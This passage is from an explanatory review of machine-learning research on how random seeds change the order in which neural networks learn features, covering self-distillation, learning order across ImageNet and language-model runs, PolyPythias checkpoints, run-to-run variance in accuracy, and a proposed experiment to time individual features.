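Part of the explanation may be that the students were not independent of their teachers. In Theorem 4, the student finishes its own race before it starts to match the teacher. The students of Pham and colleagues matched a teacher from the first step, which could favour the teacher's features in the race and leave fewer new ones to add. Pham and colleagues did find that the student's and teacher's outputs became more similar with each round. However, Allen-Zhu and Li tried both procedures for a single round and got nearly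 the same accuracy.

A second objection to the idea that different seeds lead to different features is weaker. Pham and colleagues trained students on ensembles of two to nine networks and found that more teachers gave better students, but that the ensemble always beat its student. Like the CIFAR-100 results above, this contradicts perfect distillation, in which the student matches the ensemble, but it is compatible with seeds leading to different features. Averages of independently trained networks also beat averages of successive students, which is expected if independent networks have more varied features.

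Pham and colleagues propose instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where the loss rises more slowly as the weights change. Two common measures of curvature usually fell after the first round and then fluctuated much as accuracy did. But this explanation, like the earlier one, does not account for all the measurements, including some of their own. On photographs of house numbers, the first round raised accuracy from 95.23% to 95.94% even though both measures of curvature increased. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 students reached flatter minima than networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, but were less accurate without strong augmentation.

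### When a neuron loses the race but the network doesn't

The shared error that keeps a network from learning a second feature can also keep a second neuron from learning the same feature. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows that the outcome can depend on a property of the starting weights that does not affect the network's output.

Doubling a ReLU neuron's output weight a and halving its input weights w leaves its contribution unchanged but changes how it learns. Under gradient flow, the direction of w turns at a rate proportional to a/|w|, and the imbalance a² − |w|² keeps its starting value. A neuron with a large output weight and small input weights therefore turns faster than one with the opposite imbalance.

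In the main theorem, the target is a single ReLU feature and the inputs are Gaussian. All neurons start with the same contribution and the same direction, at most 60 degrees away from the feature. If they also have the same imbalance, they stay identical and share the feature equally. If one neuron has imbalance +D, all the others have −D, and D is large enough, the +D neuron learns the whole feature and the contributions of the others go to zero.

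In an example with eight neurons and D = 32, the favoured neuron starts with a/|w| = 256 and the others with 1/256, so it turns about 65,000 times faster. It fits the target while the others have barely moved. The error then shrinks exponentially, and the others can turn by at most order 1/D² more in total. They still point away from the feature, where any contribution would increase the error, so their contributions disappear.

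Both starts lead to the same final function, so the network as a whole still learns the feature even though the slower neurons never do. Wang also trained eight neurons with different starting directions on two features. In all 20 seeds, moving the positive imbalances from one pair of neurons to another changed which neurons learned the features. This worked when each feature had one favoured neuron nearby. When both favoured neurons started nearer the same feature, other neurons could keep part of the other feature.

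A random seed that sets both layers' starting weights fixes each neuron's imbalance as well as its initial overlaps. The theorem requires large and opposite imbalances, and weight decay shrinks them, so the effect may be much weaker under ordinary training.

### What a temporary flip can leave behind

A network's hidden layers may reflect the order in which it learned features, even when it ends up computing all of them correctly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to compute several independent features, each with a separate output. In their simplest task, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

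The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later, and it eventually output both perfectly on new examples. Even so, the easy feature explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer than the hard one did. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

To separate the effects of difficulty and learning order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when they used a broader measure that also counted partial patterns of the hard feature's four inputs, but only in networks that had learned the hard feature first. Learning order and the many ways to compute a hard feature both seem to contribute to the gap.

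Frequency had a similar effect. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both. However, the feature learned first does not always explain more of the variation. ResNets trained on images of single objects learned colour before shape, yet shape explained more of the variation in their hidden layers. Training with dropout and the Adam optimiser could also lead the hard feature to explain slightly more variation than the easy one.

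These experiments changed the learning order by varying the training schedule and the data, and used different seeds only to repeat the runs. They do not show how large the lasting effect is when a change of seed reverses the order in which a network learns two equally difficult features.

Such a trace could matter if the network's hidden layers become the input for another task. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on such layers to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Because the two features are redundant here, an advantage that didn't affect the first network's answers can determine which feature the new classifier uses.

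## How repeatable the order is across real training runs

The odds of an order flip worked out so far apply to networks much simpler than the ones people use. For realistic networks, the evidence comes from running the same training procedure many times. Researchers have compared the order in which networks learn examples or skills, the training step at which each change happens, the final accuracy, and the answers to individual questions. Runs can match in some of these respects and differ in others. For example, two runs might learn the same skills in the same order and reach the same accuracy, but one might learn each skill 10% later, and the two might give different answers for hundreds of pictures.

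Most of these studies changed the starting weights and the data order together, so they measure the joint effect of both.

### The order in which networks learn pictures

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each with its own starting weights and random batches. For every photograph, they computed the share of copies that classified it correctly after a given amount of training. Most shares were close to 0 or 1 throughout training, so at any moment the copies recognised largely the same photographs. If the copies had learned photographs independently, most shares would have been near one half at 50% accuracy. As training continued, shares rose from near 0 to near 1 and rarely fell back.

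Averaging a photograph's share over all of training gives a score for how early the networks learn it. These scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50 copies. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another modern design, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, which makes almost twice as many errors. ResNet-50 first learned the photographs that AlexNet can learn, then others. Hacohen and colleagues found a shared order in every real data set they tried, including one of programmers' questions sorted by programming language. The order also hardly changed when they trained groups of networks on different random parts of the same data set.

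Convolutional networks with only linear layers also shared an order. On pictures of small mammals, they agreed with each other even more than ordinary networks did, as the theory of linear networks would suggest. But the data alone do not determine the order for every kind of learner. AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding simple ones step by step, learned the CIFAR-10 photographs in an order that correlated only 0.35 with that of neural networks.

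### How a shared order of pictures can hide a flip

The correlation of 0.99 compares averages over 13 networks, and averages agree better than single runs do. If two single runs have a correlation of r, and the rest of the variation is independent from run to run, two averages over n runs have a correlation of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If single runs correlate at 0.88, the averages of two groups of 13 runs correlate at 0.99. So the order can differ noticeably between individual runs even when the group averages nearly match.

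Redundant features can hide much larger differences between runs. In Allen-Zhu and Li's thought experiment, a network that has learned one feature per class correctly classifies the 80% of pictures that show both features and half of the rest. If half of all networks learn wheels first, every network recognises the car pictures that show both features, and half of the networks recognise each picture that shows only one. If the networks had the same accuracy but made independent errors, about 90% of them would recognise each picture, so the actual pattern would look like strong agreement even though half of all pairs of networks learned the two features in opposite orders. In a large group of networks, wheel-only and headlight-only pictures also get the same average score, so the average scores from two such groups would agree almost perfectly.

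### Data sets without a shared order

Hacohen and colleagues also built data sets that networks did not learn in a shared order. One consisted of Gabor patches, which are small blurred patterns of stripes. Its 12 classes combined three colours (red, green and blue) with four base orientations. Each class had 100 pictures, in which the patch varied in size and position and was rotated by up to 30 degrees from its base orientation, so some classes overlapped. Across 100 small convolutional networks, the share that classified each picture correctly no longer clustered around 0 and 1. Instead, the shares formed a single hump that moved slowly upwards during training, which suggests that the networks learned the pictures in different orders.

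One possible explanation from the theory is that the three colours are interchangeable by construction, so which of them a network learns first should be close to random. This is a guess, because Hacohen and colleagues did not check which colour or orientation each network learned first.

That explanation cannot apply to another artificial data set, which had two classes of random points with 3,072 coordinates each. Every coordinate had a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 in one class and 0.1 in the other. The classes overlap heavily in any single coordinate, but a rule that used all of them could be right on about 99.7% of points. The shares in 100 fully connected networks looked almost exactly as they would for independent learners. But the task has only one useful feature, the direction from one class mean to the other, so networks could not have learned features in different orders.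 Within each class, the points differ only in their noise, and which ones a half-trained network gets wrong probably depends on the random part of its weights. The lack of a consistent order of examples therefore does not prove that the order of features flipped between networks.

The shared order also disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues gave the small-mammal pictures random labels, although the networks still memorised all of them. In the earlier account of memorising, each example's own noise acts as a feature that appears only once. Many of these features have similar strengths, so the starting weights strongly influence which the network learns first.

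Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, came to a different conclusion about random labels. They trained five networks at a time and divided the number of pictures that all five classified correctly by the number that at least one did. On CIFAR-10, this agreement rose more slowly with random labels than with real ones, but it was still above the minimum that the networks' accuracies force. That minimum is a weak standard. For five networks that are each 80% accurate, it is zero, while five independent networks with that accuracy would all be right on 33% of pictures. Pliushch and colleagues report that the agreement in their experiments also exceeded the level expected from independent networks.

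The two studies used different networks, pictures and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement. Both results are also consistent with the theory. A longer noise vector is a stronger feature, so if some pictures stand out much more than others, networks could memorise those first whatever the seed.

To find out why networks learn some images early, Pliushch and colleagues compared the learning order with four simple image statistics: the number of segments, the total strength of the edges, the entropy of the brightness, and the share of frequency components needed to reconstruct the image. They found correlations with these statistics on several data sets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This supports the idea that the data largely determine the order in which networks learn images, but the statistics don't show which features a network uses.

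### The order of skills in language models

For language models, the broadest comparison is across different models rather than different seeds. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked performance on 91 small tasks during the training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple ones, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. A task counted as learned at the first saved checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed 80%.

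The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs, ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, then changes of case, word forms, translation, and finally harder and combined tasks. The models differed in size, design and training data, which makes the agreement more impressive than it would be between two runs of one model with different seeds. But these correlations don't measure how much the seed alone changes the order.

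The correlation depended heavily on the definition of learning time. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached half of its own best accuracy on it, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and the correlation for one pair of models fell to 0.09. They attribute this to weak models, which can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task. In the simplified theory, the choice of level hardly matters because features are learned abruptly, but many of these skills are evidently learned more gradually.

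Tasks that a model never learned can also raise the correlation, because Liu and colleagues tied them all for last place. Twelve of the combined tasks end with writing a word backwards, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero. If only those 12 tasks were tied for last place in two models, and the models learned the other 79 in unrelated random orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.34. With the same ties, an overall correlation of 0.81 would correspond to about 0.71 among the other 79.

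The timing was also coarse. Each model had roughly 20 checkpoints, so several tasks often passed the threshold between the same two checkpoints. The comparison cannot detect swaps in the order of those tasks, which are the swaps the theory predicts will be common.

Skills can also have a stable order because one depends on another. A model that cannot translate a word will struggle to translate it and capitalise the result, whatever its starting weights. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than either of its parts. They learned it before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. The models of racing features leave out this dependence, so part of the stable order may be unrelated to signal strength.

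Within one model, the learning curves of some tasks also help predict those of others. Liu and colleagues represented each task by the model's average internal activity while solving it, then predicted the curve of a held-out combined task from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation over training, depending on the model. The method uses curves from the same run, so it can't forecast a new run before it starts.

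### When the changes come

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide repeated runs of language models with many saved checkpoints. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each size has ten runs with different starting weights and data order. Every run lasts 143,000 steps.

To compare timing, van der Wal and colleagues computed 14 summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and spread. They fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. A stable run passes through the states in a fixed sequence. The table gives the average training step at which each transition occurs and its spread across seeds, excluding two unusual runs of the largest model.

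| Parameters | 1st transition | 2nd transition | 3rd transition | 4th transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
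| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In the four smaller models, the later transitions vary by only a few percent between seeds. The largest model is far less regular, and van der Wal and colleagues do not settle on a reason.

Individual features could be learned at different times in different runs even if the transitions are regular. The statistics summarise all the weights, so they could change smoothly while many features swap places in the order, just as the loss curve does in the theory of networks with many features. All runs also share the same schedule for raising and then lowering the learning rate, which may set the time of some transitions.

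Scores on language tasks follow a similar timeline. The models begin to answer better than chance around step 1,000. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, all seven kinds of information tested about grammar and meaning become much easier to read from the models' internal activity, at every model size.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) separates the two sources of randomness, using three runs of the 160-million-parameter model that differ only in their starting weights and three that differ only in data order. For a sample of training texts, it estimates how far each text's update moved the weights towards their final values, using the drop in the squared distance |θ* − θ|², where θ is the current weights and θ* the final ones.

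Early in training, literary texts moved the weights towards their final values more effectively than scientific and technical texts did, and later the reverse was true. This pattern was highly consistent across runs that differed only in their starting weights, and varied somewhat more across runs that differed only in data order.

The measure is limited as evidence about learning order because it shows which texts point towards a run's own endpoint, not when the model acquires a skill. It is also least reliable early in training, when a race between features would take place. In a check on a smaller model, Nishida and colleagues found that their estimates correlated with exact values at 0.62 near step 1,000 and 0.95 near step 100,000.

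### Failed runs and abilities near a threshold

Two of the 50 PolyPythias runs, both with 410 million parameters, went wrong. Their loss spiked, and their final scores were far below those of the other eight runs of that size. Their weight statistics had diverged much earlier. Both runs entered the third state too soon, never reached the fourth in the normal way, and later fell back to earlier states.

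A statistical model fitted to smaller networks could also distinguish these two runs from the rest, unless it was fitted to the very smallest networks. But its predictions were reliable only with at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so it would have saved little computing time. The theory of learning order doesn't cover failures of this kind, which come from unstable training.

Runs with different seeds can also end up with sharply different abilities without any such breakdown. Biderman and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhao and colleagues, which found that outcomes cluster across seeds when a model is close to the point where an ability emerges. Differences in timing alone could produce these clusters. Suppose a skill abruptly raises accuracy from 25% to 95%, at a step that averages 60,000 across seeds with a standard deviation of 2,000. If training stops at step 60,000, half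 the runs score 25% and half score 95%, so no run scores near the 60% average. If training stops at step 66,000, almost every run has the skill.

The puzzle experiments of Edelman and colleagues had a similar boundary, and only some runs near it succeeded. But timing is probably not the whole explanation, because Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that the clusters correspond to different internal mechanisms.

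### Same accuracy, different answers

Final accuracy is the most repeatable of the four. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points across runs.

Most of this small spread comes from the limited number of test pictures. Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves and found that the quarter of runs that did best on one half were on average only 0.02 points better than the other runs on the second half. A seed that does well on one set of pictures therefore has little advantage on another.

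The same conclusion follows from the errors on individual pictures. Let ε_i be the share of runs that get picture i wrong. If errors on different pictures are independent, the variance of the test accuracy is

(1/n²)·(ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + ε_n(1 − ε_n))

where n is the number of test pictures. This formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the measured 0.149. The difference between the two variances estimates how much runs differ in their accuracy on an unlimited supply of pictures. Its square root is only about 0.03 points.

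Shorter runs differ more in accuracy. After four passes, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points. Differences in learning time would produce this pattern if some runs had learned features by then that others still lacked, and nearly all runs caught up by the end of longer training. Jordan did not measure features, so the experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

Two runs can have nearly equal accuracy and still disagree on many pictures. The formula and the measured figures imply that ε_i(1 − ε_i) averages about 0.021 per picture. The chance that exactly one of two runs gets a picture right is twice that, or 4.2%, which is about 420 test pictures. Each run gets about half of those right, so their total scores typically differ by only about 20 pictures.

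The two runs may also give different wrong answers. Jordan gives a short proof of an earlier theorem by Jiang and colleagues that covers all disagreements. The theorem requires the runs to be calibrated as a group. For example, among the pictures that 30% of runs call a cat, 30% must be cats. If the runs are calibrated this way, two runs disagree exactly as often as a single run is wrong. The condition holds approximately in practice, so at 94.42% accuracy two runs should disagree on about 5.6% of pictures.

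Small language models disagree far more. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then fell to about 0.5. The early peak may have occurred because all the models first gave the same wrong answers. With four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Training can therefore follow nearly the same schedule from every seed and still produce models that often answer differently.

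Fine-tuning, in which an already trained model learns a new task, can be even less repeatable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, so the choice of seed can noticeably change the larger model's accuracy.

### Do the errors look like missing features?

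Jordan's results can be used to test the simplest version of the multi-view theory, although the experiment had a different purpose. In that version, a network that has not learned headlights fails on every car that shows only headlights. If half of the runs lack the feature, two such pictures would both be wrong in 50% of runs, compared with 25% if the errors were independent. Even if only 7% of runs lacked it, the figures would be 7% and 0.5%.

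Of the roughly 50 million pairs of pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set, Jordan found only five whose errors differed from independence by more than 2 percentage points. At least for this network and training procedure, this is strong evidence against a few large features that appear or not depending on the seed and decide the answer for whole groups of pictures.

The small spread in true accuracy supports the same conclusion. If missing features caused all the errors, an error rate of 5.6% would mean that about 11% of pictures show only one of their class's two features. With a 70-to-30 split between the two features in each of the ten classes, true accuracy would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The measured standard deviation is about 20 times smaller.

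A version with many small features is still possible. If each class has many redundant features and most pictures show several of them, a missing feature changes the prediction for only a few pictures, and the combination of features that determines the prediction varies from picture to picture. Errors would then look almost independent. Averaging networks can improve accuracy in this case too, because a majority vote is right on every picture that most of the networks classify correctly. So the ensemble gains described earlier do not require a few large features that depend on the seed.

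Training runs may differ more in accuracy on unusual test pictures than on ordinary ones. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated that their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan does not identify the cause, but redundant features would have this effect. A photograph usually shows an object's colour, texture and outline, while a sketch may show only the outline. Networks that rely on outlines to different degrees could therefore be equally accurate on photographs but differ on sketches.

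The effect of tiny changes is harder to reconcile with the theory. Changing a single starting weight made two short runs disagree on about 7% of their predictions. Other researchers found that changing one bit can cause as much disagreement as using an entirely new seed, and Jordan confirmed this but found that the effect depends on the length of training. Such a change barely affects any initial overlap, so in the simplified race it would reverse only near-exact ties.

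Most disagreement between real runs on individual pictures therefore probably does not come from the initial overlaps deciding which features are learned first. Large learning rates and random batches may amplify small differences until they affect the outcome, or the disagreement may concern borderline pictures and have little to do with which features a network learned. Earlier studies also disagree on whether the starting weights or the data order matter more, which is less surprising if almost any small change can cause the full amount of disagreement between runs.

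### An experiment that would time the features themselves

A direct test would train perhaps 100 networks from different starting weights. All of them would see the same batches in the same order, with the random rounding of parallel hardware switched off. The data would contain named features of known strength, including several pairs of nearly equal strength. Separate test pictures would show each feature alone. A feature's learning time would be the first checkpoint at which a network passes a fixed accuracy on that feature's test pictures and stays above it.

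Comparing flip rates across pairs of features would then show how the rate depends on the ratio of their strengths. Repeating the experiment with smaller starting weights would distinguish the two kinds of growth, because flips between unequal features should become rarer under exponential growth and persist under a power law with p ≥ 3. Recording every neuron's initial overlaps would allow a test of whether greedy maximum selection predicts the order in each run. Training another 100 networks with identical starting weights and different data orders would show how many flips come from the data order.

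Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into features, can find different features when they start from different random weights. If each run had its own autoencoder, a difference between runs could come from the autoencoders rather than the models. Testing the models with pictures that show one known feature avoids this problem.

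None of the studies described here ran this experiment. Hacohen and colleagues measured when networks learned individual pictures, Liu and colleagues measured when different models learned particular skills, and van der Wal and colleagues measured when weight statistics changed. The last group proposes using its runs to link those changes to the formation of particular circuits (groups of components that perform a specific function), but leaves this to future work.

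The released PolyPythias checkpoints would already allow a limited test of whether language models learn features in the same order across seeds. After step 1,000, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they cannot reveal the order of features learned within the same interval. With only ten seeds per model size, the test could also miss occasional swaps. If two features swap order in 10% of runs, there is a 35% chance of seeing no swap in ten runs.
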